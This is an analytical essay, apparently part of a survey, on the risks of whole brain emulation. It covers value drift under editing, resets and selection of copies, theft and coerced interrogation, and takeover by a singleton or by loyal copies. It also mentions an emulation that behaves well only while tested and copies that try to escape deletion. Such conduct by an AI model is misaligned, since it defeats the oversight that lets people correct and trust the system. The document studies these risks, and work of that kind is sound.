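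Copying makes the first view harder to defend. If an operator starts two emulations from one scan, they are two different people within minutes, so they can't both be identical to the original, and there is no reason to say that only one of them is. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that someone facing the scan should care whether their memories and character will continue, not whether a successor will be identical to them. On his view, having two successors is about as good as ordinary survival.

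Many people find this hard to accept when they imagine a scan that leaves the original unharmed. If a woman woke from such a scan and met her emulation, she would probably not agree to be killed on the grounds that she now existed elsewhere. Parfit's supporters can reply that her fear is natural but mistaken. Existing scanning methods destroy the brain, so she would have to decide before the scan whether she agreed with Parfit's supporters.

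## Editing, resetting and copying by operators who misunderstand values

An emulation could gradually stop caring about what the original person cared about, even if it passed every test and its operators meant well. Value preservation means keeping those concerns intact through copying, running and modification. Operators could undermine it with decisions that look like routine engineering, such as upgrading the emulation's memory or restoring last week's backup.

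Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that copying errors need hardly ever occur, because a computer can check a copy against the original before anyone runs it. He worries more about growth, learning and enhancement, whose effects on character may be impossible to predict. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes human values as a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If this is right, an emulation's values are not stored separately, so operators could not lock them before working on the rest.

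### Making an emulation more intelligent

Operators might try to raise an emulation's intelligence by adding neurons to the areas that support working memory. In an online debate in 2010, sceptics argued that it is very hard to do this without also altering the emulation's preferences. Nobody has a good theory of what human preferences are, so engineers can't identify what they need to hold constant. Rules of thumb about ordinary people are likely to fail for a mind unlike any that has existed. The sceptics concluded that operators would get either almost no improvement or a gradual change in values. An emulation whose values had shifted slightly would have no reason to want the old ones back, so the change would not correct itself.

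An upgrade could make an emulation less trustworthy without touching any circuit that seems to involve values. A woman might keep her promises partly on principle and partly because she can never be sure of getting away with breaking one. If an upgrade lets her emulation work out exactly when nobody would notice, it may start to break promises. Its operators would see higher test scores and better arguments for whatever it decided to do.

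Small losses can also add up. If each upgrade preserved 98% of what the woman cared about (nobody can really measure values this way), then after 20 upgrades the emulation would have

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

of her values. Operators who compared each version only with the one before would see a 2% change every time and might approve all 20 upgrades. They should therefore keep the first version and compare every later one with it.

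Others in the debate replied that people's values already change over a lifetime, and that few of us think this is terrible. A more intelligent emulation might even understand its deepest values better and act on them more consistently. They also objected that the sceptics had shown values might drift, but not how likely serious drift was. This last objection is a good one, because being unable to guarantee that values will survive doesn't show that they won't.

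The sceptics' argument also applies mainly to edits of the brain itself. Faster hardware and better software tools would make an emulation more capable without changing its circuits, although one that ran thousands of times faster than everybody else would be very isolated. Anna Salamon, an AI safety researcher, is more worried about editing, and warns in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". If operators make large edits, some change in values is expected unless prevented, and it is plausible even if they only add speed and tools.

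### Adjusting mood and diligence

Operators may also want an emulation to be happier or to work harder. The simplest method would be to change the strength of one chemical signal throughout the emulated brain, as a drug does in a biological one. Some patients on dopamine drugs start to gamble or shop compulsively, which shows that such a change can affect what people pursue as well as how they feel.

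Suppose operators reduce the anxiety of a very anxious emulation that inspects bridges. It sleeps better and finishes more reports, but its anxiety had also made it recheck doubtful welds. The operators would see more reports and fewer complaints, and the emulation would say that it feels much better and doesn't want to be changed back. Its approval is poor evidence that the edit was harmless, because the edit may have produced the approval.

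A copy saved before the edit would be a better judge. Operators could show it an unlabeled mix of its own decisions and the edited emulation's, and ask which ones it would refuse to defend. They could also make every edit expire after a month, so that the emulation decides in its original mood whether to renew it.

Some people hope to use digital drugs to improve an emulation's values. Such an edit might make someone calmer or more trusting, but it is hard to see how it could change one aim without affecting the others. Unintended changes in values are expected unless prevented, because operators would be tempted to make many adjustments and judge most of them by how much work got done.

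### Training a cheaper imitation

To save money, operators might replace the emulation with the kind of small imitation network mentioned earlier, which learns to predict what the emulation would do in each situation.

Most of the emulation's decisions would be routine. If only one in 100,000 involved a conflict between profit and somebody's safety, a network that always chose profit could still match the emulation in 99.999% of cases. The operators would see that score and far lower costs.

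Predicting a person can also be harder than being that person, because to predict well the network has to estimate the probability of everything the person might do, while the person only does one thing. Training might therefore produce something like a skilled actor, who portrays the person accurately in familiar situations but acts differently from the person in new ones. Nobody knows whether such a network would have aims of its own.

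Supporters of imitation think these problems can be solved. They suggest training the network on recordings of brain activity as well as behaviour, which would make it more likely to reproduce the causes of a decision. They would also start with an untrained network, because a large existing AI model might bring in abilities and tendencies that the person never had. Brain activity is much easier to record in an emulation than in a living person, since operators can record every simulated neuron.

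Operators could also put the full emulation through thousands of rare dilemmas and train the network on its responses. Once the network was in use, they could refer any unusual decision back to the emulation. This would be practical if such decisions were rare, but the network would have to identify them, and a network that misses the moral side of a decision may not flag it as unusual. Losing some of the person's values this way is expected unless prevented.

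### Restoring a saved state

Resets look like the safest thing an operator could do, because they return the emulation to an already tested state. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how they could also raise productivity. Operators would save the emulation regularly and choose the save from when it worked best. For each short task, they would start a fresh copy from that save and delete the copy when the task was done. No copy would run long enough to get tired or bored, or for its values to change much.

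A reset restores the old values exactly but removes everything the emulation has learned since, including moral lessons. If the emulation discovers on Thursday that a shortcut injured somebody and resolves never to use it again, resetting it to its Wednesday state makes it willing to use the shortcut again. It also forgets any promises it made on Thursday.

The choice of saved state matters too. A person's most productive morning may be one they spent absorbed in a problem, without thinking about anyone else. If operators start every copy from the state saved that morning, a passing mood becomes the emulation's whole character. The operators would see steady output and no drift, and would probably conclude that the method worked.

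*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that constant resets would prevent competent work, because pursuing a goal requires learning about the world. It proposes having copies that have changed less supervise those that need to learn for longer. The supervisors might not understand every detail, but they could block anything catastrophic. For an important decision, operators could restore several copies, brief each one differently and take a majority vote.

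Voting among copies works well against random errors. If each of five copies has an independent 10% chance of deciding wrongly, the majority will be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But copies restored from the same state have the same blind spots, so a consideration that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

*AGI and Lock-in* also acknowledges that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. Some people would regard deleting an hour-old copy as no worse than forgetting an hour, while others would regard it as killing someone. A copy that holds the second view may behave differently if it knows it has an hour to live. Resets can be expected to erase moral lessons unless operators prevent this, for example by letting the emulation leave notes for its next copy. It is plausible that resets would also permanently distort the emulation's character.

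### Keeping the copies that work best

Values can change across a population of copies even if nobody edits any of them. Shulman describes how operators could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. He expects some operators would also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

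Selecting copies by score is dangerous because a copy can score well by lacking a scruple. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 copies have become willing to mislead customers, and that this gives each of them a 30% chance of finishing in the top ten, compared with 0.7% for each of the others. The top ten will then include about three of these copies, so their share rises from 1% to about 30% in a single round of selection.

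Weaker selection takes longer but can be just as thorough. Consider a variant that starts as 1 copy in 1,000 and that operators copy 5% faster than the others in each generation. After n generations, its share of the population is

1.05ⁿ / (1.05ⁿ + 999).

| Generations | Variant's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 11.6% |
| 150 | 60% |
| 200 | 94.5% |

At one generation a week, this takes a little under four years. If operators copy the variant faster because it gets 5% more done, average output rises by less than 5% over the whole period. They would see a slight improvement and no particular event to investigate.

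In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argues that a free market would select between copies without any operator intending it. His example is an emulated contract lawyer who will agree to be copied if her copy can earn enough to make its life worth living. Lawyers like her keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest any of them will accept. By then, a large share of contract lawyers are copies of whichever one will work for the least. Investors speed this up by lending to the people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people are the most likely to repay.

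Hanson expects that over many generations, the most successful emulations will be those whose values bring their line of copies the highest long-term return. Emulations that dislike being copied lose ground, and so do those that copy themselves recklessly. The survivors spend little on luxuries, and having children is a poor investment for them. They regard the end of one copy as hardly worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Hanson doesn't think this is bad for them, because they prefer many poor copies to one rich one.

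Shulman thinks competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Only such groups could make full use of short-lived copies and mass experiments, because self-interested copies would try to escape deletion. If an alteration raised output but risked causing insanity or changing values, groups that refused it might be unable to pay for their hardware.

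In a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that these groups would grow very large. Organisms and small teams often share values closely, but nations rarely do, and detecting every small divergence could take a lot of resources. Copies that have adapted to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned, so a group that kept returning to one central version would innovate less. Contracts could provide most of the same benefits, since a copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running. This argument against enormous superorganisms is persuasive, but it gives much less reason to think ordinary human values would be safe, because a market that runs on such contracts would still favour people who accept short, hard lives.

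Both accounts depend on emulations being cheap. Even on the lowest estimate given earlier, an hour of an emulation's work would have to become 40 times cheaper to compete with a senior professional's. Hanson also assumed in 1994 that human-level AI would be harder to build than an emulation, which now looks unlikely. Market selection on the scale he describes is therefore speculative, but harmful selection by operators who keep their best performers is expected unless they act against it. They could prevent most of it by starting each generation from the original saved state and carrying over only the training methods, so that a variant's advantage cannot build up.

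### Letting an emulation modify itself

An emulation has more reason than its operators to protect its values. An emulated mother would refuse an edit that made her indifferent to her children, because she wants somebody to look after them. But she might easily accept an edit without knowing it would have this effect, since people understand their own minds poorly.

The reward system is an obvious target for editing. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to get more reward over time, and warns that a mind without a fixed purpose may become nihilistic. An emulation that had to study tax law might make itself enjoy the subject. But if the edit made all work more enjoyable, the emulation might lose interest in its friends.

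Bostrom describes a slower route, in which emulations hand over parts of their thinking to specialised modules. An emulation might start by buying arithmetic from a company that does it better, then do the same with language, and finally let another module manage its life. Each purchase makes sense, but Bostrom fears the process could end in a rich, productive society in which nobody is conscious.

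Operators would see an efficient emulation that was pleased with its choices. They would also find it harder to check, because its brain would no longer match the scan or any human data. Letting the emulation propose edits but not make them would be safer. An unedited copy could test and veto each proposal, and edits to the reward system could require a long delay. Salamon compares the brain to badly organised software, which suggests that rapid self-improvement would be difficult and operators would have some time to notice problems. Serious value change through self-modification is plausible.

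### Wei Dai's five remedies

The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued that the dangers of emulation are limited and foreseeable, whereas with AI designed from scratch, an assumption that looks harmless could turn out to be disastrous. He listed five dangers of emulation and suggested a remedy for each.

| Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The scanned person has bad values | Choose the person carefully |
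| The scan or model is inaccurate | Test it thoroughly before running it at human speed or faster |
| Values change as the emulation gets older | Reset it periodically |
| Competition between copies changes their values | Take over the world and form a singleton |
| Self-modification changes values | After forming the singleton, research self-modification thoroughly before using it |

Choosing the person carefully would help, but good behaviour in ordinary life is weak evidence of how someone would use enormous power. People would also disagree about whom to choose. Testing has the limits described earlier. Periodic resets would stop slow drift, but they would also erase whatever the emulation had learned.

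The fourth remedy is much more drastic: a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control selection in the long run, because it would have no outside competitors. If one country protected humane but less productive minds while its rivals maximised output, the rivals would outgrow it, and it would have to abandon the policy or lose its influence.

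When Wei Dai made his proposal, another participant asked why only one group would have the technology, and why the group that cared most about safety would win a race. Wei Dai answered that a major government might gain a large lead through something like the Manhattan Project. Salamon notes that the United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb, and that the same lead would give emulations running at 1,000 times human speed 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

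The hardware costs estimated in 2026 make these numbers look much less impressive. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give the emulations only 20 subjective years. Running a thousand of them would cost about $350 billion a year, and other AI systems would probably be cheaper and more capable by then. A successful takeover by emulations is therefore speculative.

Another problem is that the emulations would take over before anyone had done the research on self-modification, so the world would have to rely on careful selection, testing and resets. Selection would be difficult because it is hard to trust the character of someone who agrees to take over the world. If these safeguards missed a fault, the singleton could make it permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution run by AI could preserve its goals for millions of years by correcting digital errors and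 storing copies in many places. These methods would preserve bad values as reliably as good ones.

Bostrom says that a singleton could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers, so it doesn't have to begin with a takeover. He suggests taxing harmful forms of outsourcing and subsidising humane minds instead of banning everything dangerous. Shulman imagines rival states using joint inspection teams, with copies loyal to each side. Regular resets would prevent the inspectors from taking secrets home. Such an agreement would be easier to enforce while each emulation needed a large data centre, which is hard to hide. It would also give governments time for Wei Dai's fifth remedy, which is sensible and doesn't require a takeover.

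### Changes that the person would accept

Like other kinds of divergence, a change in values is not always a failure. An emulation that spent ten years nursing the sick might reasonably come to care more about pain and less about money.

The emulation's approval is not enough to show that a change was good. People usually endorse the way their values have developed, but they judge with the values they have now. Operators could instead ask an earlier version of the emulation, but it may lack the experience to understand the change.

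*AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs that a mind's values have drifted. Its new wishes may plainly contradict values it had clearly stated. A less informed version of the mind may hear a fair summary of the new wishes and be confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken. Or copies of the mind may reach different conclusions because they heard the same arguments in a different order, which they would agree shouldn't matter.

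A reasonable rule would be to accept a change if both the changed emulation and a restored earlier version approve of it, once the earlier version has heard a fair account of the reasons. If only the changed emulation approves, operators should treat the change as a failure until they know more. They should consult the first version as well as the one from just before the change, since a person might accept each of 50 small changes but be appalled by the combined result.

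Operators could also be too cautious. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution afraid of value drift could stop its members from investigating new philosophical ideas. An emulation under such a ban might hold the same opinions for centuries, which would make it a poor copy of a person who enjoyed changing their mind.

The rule has an uncomfortable consequence when the original person was cruel. His earlier version might reject any change that made him kinder, and such a change would then count as a failure of value preservation, even if everyone who dealt with him was better off. Operators might be right to make the change anyway, but they would be replacing his values with their own and shouldn't call it a repair.

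## Theft, coercion and seizure of power

Well-meaning operators can damage an emulation by accident. Even if the scan and the model are perfect, other people might deliberately mistreat an emulation or use it to dominate everyone else.

### Stealing a copy

An emulation is a set of files, so anyone who copies the files has a copy of the person. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation, and that illicit copying might go undetected. Theft of an emulation is harder to remedy than a leaked password, because the victim can't take back what the copy knows, including her employer's secrets and her greatest fears.

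An emulation of 2 petabytes, the central figure in the 2026 cost estimate, would take more than 18 days to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A remote thief would have to go unnoticed throughout, so a dishonest employee may be the greater danger. Running the copy would take about 20,000 chips, which together draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much power as 10,000 homes. Some governments could afford and hide such an operation, but few criminals could.

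A thief who can't afford to run a stolen emulation could store it until computing gets cheaper, since a stored copy doesn't age. If the cost of computing halved every two years, an hour of emulation that costs $40,000 now would cost about $40 in 20 years. Shulman expects unprecedented incentives for piracy if emulations become common workers, because their labour would make up a far larger share of business costs than any software does today.

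### Why computer security matters so much

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) provide the main analysis of these dangers in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* They conclude that the risk depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

An emulation needs processor time to run, and more processor time allows more copies or faster ones. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. One of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science-fiction project's forum.

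An example with invented numbers shows how much theft could matter. Suppose a group controls 1% of the world's suitable hardware. If it has to buy more, and its share grows by 10% a year, it will take about 41 years to reach half. If its emulations can break into other people's computers, and its share grows by 50% a month, it will take about ten months. Rival governments that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

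Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. A data centre that can run one emulation on today's chips could run 1,000 on chips a thousand times better. If scientists solved the last problem in brain modelling only after such chips were common, the world could go from no emulations to huge numbers very quickly.

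More tentatively, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Scans of many people would then be available when the first working model appeared, so the initial population of emulations would be larger. If scanning came last, the first person scanned might have no equals for some time.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended open science and open-source code because they found some reason to think that the computers running emulations can be secured. In that case, they thought openness would make emulation safer, since many groups could build emulations, making a monopoly less likely, and outsiders could check the software for faults. Openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, because a thief who stole a person's files would already have the software to run them.

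### Whether their advice still holds

AI has since strengthened both attackers and defenders. As of 2026, AI agents can find software flaws and carry out much of an intrusion, so attackers need less skill and can try more targets. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but they still have to write, test and install fixes, and many computer owners are slow to install them. In the long run, AI may favour defenders by proving that programs are free of certain kinds of flaw, but such proofs would not protect against bribed employees.

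For now, a careful operator might protect one data centre, but a large share of the world's processors remains easy to steal. By Eckersley and Sandberg's own reasoning, this weakens the case for openness. A project could still publish its animal data and test results, but it should be much more cautious about releasing software that can run a human scan and never release the scan itself.

The advice to hurry also looks weaker now. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that human emulations, if they ever come, will probably arrive in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests they could arrive several years after AGI, but probably not within several months, because preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain takes months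 by itself. By then, fast chips would be plentiful and the most capable attackers would be AI systems. A participant in the science-fiction forum's discussion thought that such systems could hack or enslave an emulation relatively easily.

Even if a project managed to speed up emulation, it would not necessarily make the world safer. 80,000 Hours points out that people might then face two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to more capable AI.

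### Forced work, interrogation and deletion

Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something that only the second can provide, and the second is free to withhold it. An emulation depends in this way on its operator for its senses, contact with others and continued existence, and unlike a small child, who is almost as dependent, it does not grow out of this.

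A human worker can resign, go on strike or do the job badly. If an emulation refuses to work, its operator can delete it and start again from a state saved before the refusal. The operator can repeat this until an emulation agrees, and that emulation won't know that earlier ones refused.

Resets would make interrogation more effective for the same reason. Suppose each attempt to get a secret from a stolen copy has an independent 1% chance of success. After 500 attempts, each on a fresh copy, the chance that at least one has worked is

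1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

At an hour each, the attempts would cost $20 million, which a government might pay for an important secret. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because all the copies share one character, and some people might never give in. But the secret is lost if even one copy in 500 talks.

Even a well-intentioned project would face hard decisions about deleting emulations. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stops working on a project because it no longer sees the work's value.

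### What the law would protect today

An emulation would have almost no legal protection of its own. Courts would probably treat it as software and data owned by someone else. They could punish a thief for breaking into a computer or infringing copyright, but the legal victim would be the owner, not the emulation. European data protection law generally covers only living people, and the person who was emulated would be dead. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and a court might apply them to emulations.

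Sandberg wants emulations to have strict privacy and legal protection, or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. He also mentions encryption and tamper-resistant chips. Chomanski objects that ordinary, self-interested people would have to enforce these protections. Officials who license the creation of emulations might serve the industry rather than the emulations, and some studies have found that investigations by child protection services do not improve children's wellbeing. There is also little solid evidence about how well research ethics boards protect research participants.

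He therefore prefers competition. Emulations would earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, and would leave an agency that neglected them. Alternatively, they would choose their citizenship and pay taxes to whichever country treated them best.

This seems unlikely to work for the first emulations. An emulation that costs far more to run than its work is worth has no income to spare. Its operator could also control every message it sends or receives, so it might not be able to hire anybody. Chomanski's other suggestion is more practical. If an emulation counts as the same person as the original, people could sign contracts to protect their emulations before their brains are scanned. An independent trust could then pay for inspections and sue the operator if it broke the agreement.

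Emulated animals could not sign anything. The US Animal Welfare Act doesn't protect laboratory rats and mice, which are the mammals most likely to be emulated early. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on an emulated animal's behalf and keep part of the damages.

Emulations would also need protection that lasts. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* worries that people will secretly run emulations on private servers and do whatever they like to the emulations. The commenter adds that governments respect people's rights partly because people can rise up, which emulations on private servers can't do. Hiding emulations would become much easier if one could run on a desktop computer.

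### When safety and good treatment conflict

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that even a company trying to protect the public would probably mistreat an emulation. In their story, set in 2080, the company OpenMind combines scans of thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma. She starts out incoherent, passes through something like dreaming or psychosis, and eventually thinks as well as a normal adult. To align her, meaning to make her goals fit human values, OpenMind tests her, changes her brain whenever she chooses badly, erases her memory and tests her again. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this plausibly wrongs her.

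| Wrong | What OpenMind does |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes Emma for its own purposes, knowing that the process will harm her |
| Destruction | Deletes many earlier versions and copies |
| Suffering | Links unwanted thoughts to fear, and tests her with betrayal and bereavement |
| Deception | Lets her believe she has escaped, to see what she does |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs such as that humans shouldn't dominate AI |
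| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts without telling her |
| Exploitation | Sells her labour without paying her |
| Confinement | Keeps her in its laboratory and in virtual worlds |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities, including her ability to change her own values |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or say in the rules she lives under |

Many of these are ordinary safety precautions. If Emma always knew when OpenMind was testing her, she could behave well until her release, so an honest company would learn less about her. Encryption that kept operators out of an emulation's mind would also stop them from noticing that it was planning a crime.

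OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not exist otherwise. Bradley and Saad answer that later pleasures don't cancel a wrong, and that giving one copy pleasure does nothing for another copy that OpenMind has deleted. They also doubt that companies would pay for such compensation, since most shoppers choose cheap meat over meat from animals that lived well.

The company might also claim that less scrupulous rivals would win if it slowed down. But if every company reasons like this, their fear of losing causes the race they cite as a reason not to slow down.

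Making Emma happy to serve would not be enough either. OpenMind can't give her those values at the start, so it has to mistreat her to instil them. Her consent doesn't justify this mistreatment, because the process that produces her consent begins before she can give it.

The objection about consent is weaker for an emulation of one particular person. Emma is a blend of thousands of people, so nobody could consent on her behalf, whereas a volunteer could read about the tests before the scan and agree to them. The emulation could still change its mind, and it is hard to give informed consent to deceptions that only work if they are a surprise. But advance consent to a limited set of tests, with a right to stop, would answer much of the objection.

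Uncertainty about consciousness doesn't remove the problem. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's, and no airline could impose a 1% risk of serious harm on its passengers. The scale of the harm in their story, though, depends on cheap computing. One stage of Emma's training lasts about 10 million subjective years, which would cost at least $700 trillion at 2026 prices, several times the world's annual output.

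They suggest a moratorium until developers have a plan for both problems. Failing that, they suggest bans on particular designs, more research, taxes on mistreatment and legal protection. For a first human emulation, a sensible compromise would be to limit its power instead of reshaping its mind, because an emulation that can't control anything important needs much less deception and editing to be safe.

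### Loyal copies and permanent rulers

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says a single emulation could turn into a vast population that humans can't keep up with if it runs much faster than a brain and is easy to copy.

Copies would also be unusually good conspirators. If a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of informing the police, the chance that nobody informs is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the conspirators are 1,000 identical copies that all decide alike, the chance is 99%. Real copies would have different experiences, so the chance would fall in between, but a plotter could test one copy in staged situations before making the rest.

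Shulman describes how a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies whose loyalty it had tested, and replace each one with a fresh copy before its opinions changed. It could assign a copy to watch each of the remaining residents. He notes that such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. It might also be more willing to go to war. Ordinary people would refuse to launch a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy but leave 90% of their own population dead, but copies that care only about their shared cause might accept, because they could soon replace their dead.

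In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that making minds this loyal could make them less mentally agile. He also thinks emulations would need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by other emulations.

Running costs are a bigger obstacle. In a country of 10 million people, a watcher for each resident would cost $3,500 trillion a year at 2026 prices. Prices would have to fall 350,000-fold to bring this down to $1,000 per resident. By then, other AI could probably do the watching for less.

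Elections would also be vulnerable if emulations became cheap and every copy had a vote, because a candidate could win by making copies of a supporter. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. *3. Uploading*, from a series of essays on AI and ethics, proposes that all the copies of a person, and the original if still alive, share one vote. This would remove the incentive to copy supporters, but a million copies that had lived apart for 20 years would be a million different people sharing one vote.

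A single emulation could be enough to prolong a dictatorship. Dictators grow old and die, which gives their countries a chance to change, but 80,000 Hours warns that digital people, who don't age or die, could lock in their values for a very long time. An emulated dictator would cost $350 million a year at the central estimate, which many governments could afford. The dictator's supporters would have to accept the emulation as their leader, and it would depend entirely on the technicians who run it. They could edit it, reset it or give it false information about the country, so the real power might pass to them.

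### A faithful copy of an ordinary person

An emulation could also be dangerous even if nobody steals it or uses it to seize power. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists three reasons Bostrom has given for thinking emulation is a safer route to AGI: humans and emulations should understand each other, emulations should share human motives and values, and the transition should be slower. The paper adds that flaws in all three are easy to find.

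The claim that emulations would have human values is ambiguous. *3. Uploading* argues that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires. A man who wants safety, admiration and the best for his children has human values, but he may still take what belongs to other people's children. Few autocrats have served their citizens well, though *3. Uploading* concedes that people who become autocrats may be a biased sample.

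Most of us behave decently partly because we need colleagues and friends, fear the police, and can't do much alone. An emulation with great power might lose all these restraints. If it ran 1,000 times faster than a brain, a week between meetings with humans would feel like 19 years. At five times human speed, the same week would feel like five weeks, which would be lonely but bearable, especially with other emulations for company.

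Satisfying an emulation's desires in a virtual world wouldn't necessarily make it harmless. *3. Uploading* points out that dictators don't give up power once they live in luxury, because they also want obedience and admiration and have made enemies. It predicts that whoever improves their own mind fastest will dominate everyone else, including the other emulations, and describes uploading as more dangerous than AI. It proposes a legal system run by a well-aligned AI that is smarter than any of the emulations, but this offers little help if nobody can build such an AI.

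A commenter replies that people could switch off emulations that cause trouble, or copy them less often. This is a good answer while someone else controls the data centre where an emulation runs, but not once the emulation controls it.

Choosing the person carefully, the first of Wei Dai's remedies, would help only a little. *Uploading Brain into Computer* recommends informed volunteers of a suitable age without brain injuries or mental disorders. These criteria would exclude some people whose brains are hard to emulate, but many tyrants would have met them. It would be safer to give the emulation little authority, require human approval for important decisions, and let several people who don't work for the operator switch it off.

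### Which dangers need cheap emulations

The ratings below assume that a project has produced a working human emulation.

| Danger | What it needs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a stored copy | One emulation | Expected unless prevented |
| Forced work, coercive interrogation or unwanted deletion | One emulation | Expected unless prevented |
| A faithful emulation that abuses its power | One emulation with real authority | Plausible |
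| An emulated dictator who stays in office indefinitely | One emulation and a willing state | Plausible |
| Forced labour on a large scale | Cheap emulations | Speculative |
| An army or police force of loyal copies | Cheap emulations | Speculative |
| World domination through stolen computers | Cheap, fast emulations and weak security | Speculative |

The last three failures are speculative mainly because other AI is likely to be cheaper. An employer has no reason to enslave an emulation if ordinary software does the same work for less, and a government that wants obedient soldiers could use robots. Cheap AI does much less to prevent the first four, because it can't replace a particular person's secrets or a dead leader's claim to be obeyed.

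## Projects that stop partway

Most of the failures described so far can happen only if a project gets as far as running an emulation. The two largest attempts to model a whole brain ended in 2023 and 2024 without producing a faithful emulation of any animal.

### The Blue Brain and Human Brain projects

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded both the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project. Blue Brain opened in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss university, and set out to build a digital rodent brain. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, and Markram said it would simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Most of the figures below come from the projects' own accounts: Blue Brain's *Press Resources* and *Timeline and Achievements*, and the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*.

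| | Blue Brain | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|
| Ran | 2005 to 2024 | 2013 to 2023 |
| Size | More than 350 employees over its lifetime | €607 million, more than 500 researchers |
| Papers | More than 280 | More than 3,000 |
| Left behind | Modelling software, over 5,000 reconstructed neuron shapes, over 100,000 electrical recordings | An atlas of about 200 brain regions, an online research platform, models for planning epilepsy surgery |

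Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the Human Brain Project's backers had promised it €1 billion. The EU supplied €406 million of the money the project received, and partners supplied the rest.

In 2014, Markram and two colleagues on the executive committee cut a large part of the Human Brain Project's research on cognition. Eighteen laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. Mediators recommended, among other changes, that the project choose fewer aims, and ones it could achieve in the time it had (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*). A larger board replaced the executive committee in 2015. The project then put much of its effort into EBRAINS, a platform where scientists share brain data and modelling tools.

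Pipa and colleagues judge the result a success. The project beat nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS. But it did not come close to simulating a human brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, told Nature, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

Blue Brain also ended by declaring success. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* uses "mission accomplished" to mean that the project overcame most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. These models are not copies of any particular mouse's brain. Nobody has mapped more than about a cubic millimetre of rodent brain, so modellers have to infer most of the connections. One of Blue Brain's rat models has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain (Schons 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*).

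Better management could not have supplied the data that the Human Brain Project lacked, although critics usually blame poor management and a lack of focus. Markram promised a cell-by-cell simulation when nobody could measure how most of those cells were connected. The project's atlas comes from brain sections 20 micrometres thick, several hundred times too thick for tracing synapses.

Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, future teams will also be tempted to overpromise. A team that promises a human emulation in ten years may get funded and then lose its backers' trust, but a more modest goal, such as a good zebrafish emulation in ten years, may never attract the money to start.

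### What a human project could leave unfinished

Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project left useful work behind, including Blue Brain's calcium-based learning rule, described earlier. But shared data can disappear if funding ends. In 2023, the European Commission turned down a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running, then granted the same sum in 2024, to last until 2026.

A human project would be harder to wind down. By a 2026 estimate, the images from one brain would take up about 10 exabytes even after 100-fold compression. Renting cloud storage for them would cost $2.4 billion a year, and buying the hardware would cost $100 million to $500 million. If the project ran out of money after scanning but before tracing, somebody would have to pay for storage or delete the only record of a person whose brain no longer exists. If it ran out halfway through scanning, the images would cover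 only half of the volunteer's brain. A project could prevent the worst of this by setting aside money for storage before it starts cutting the brain.

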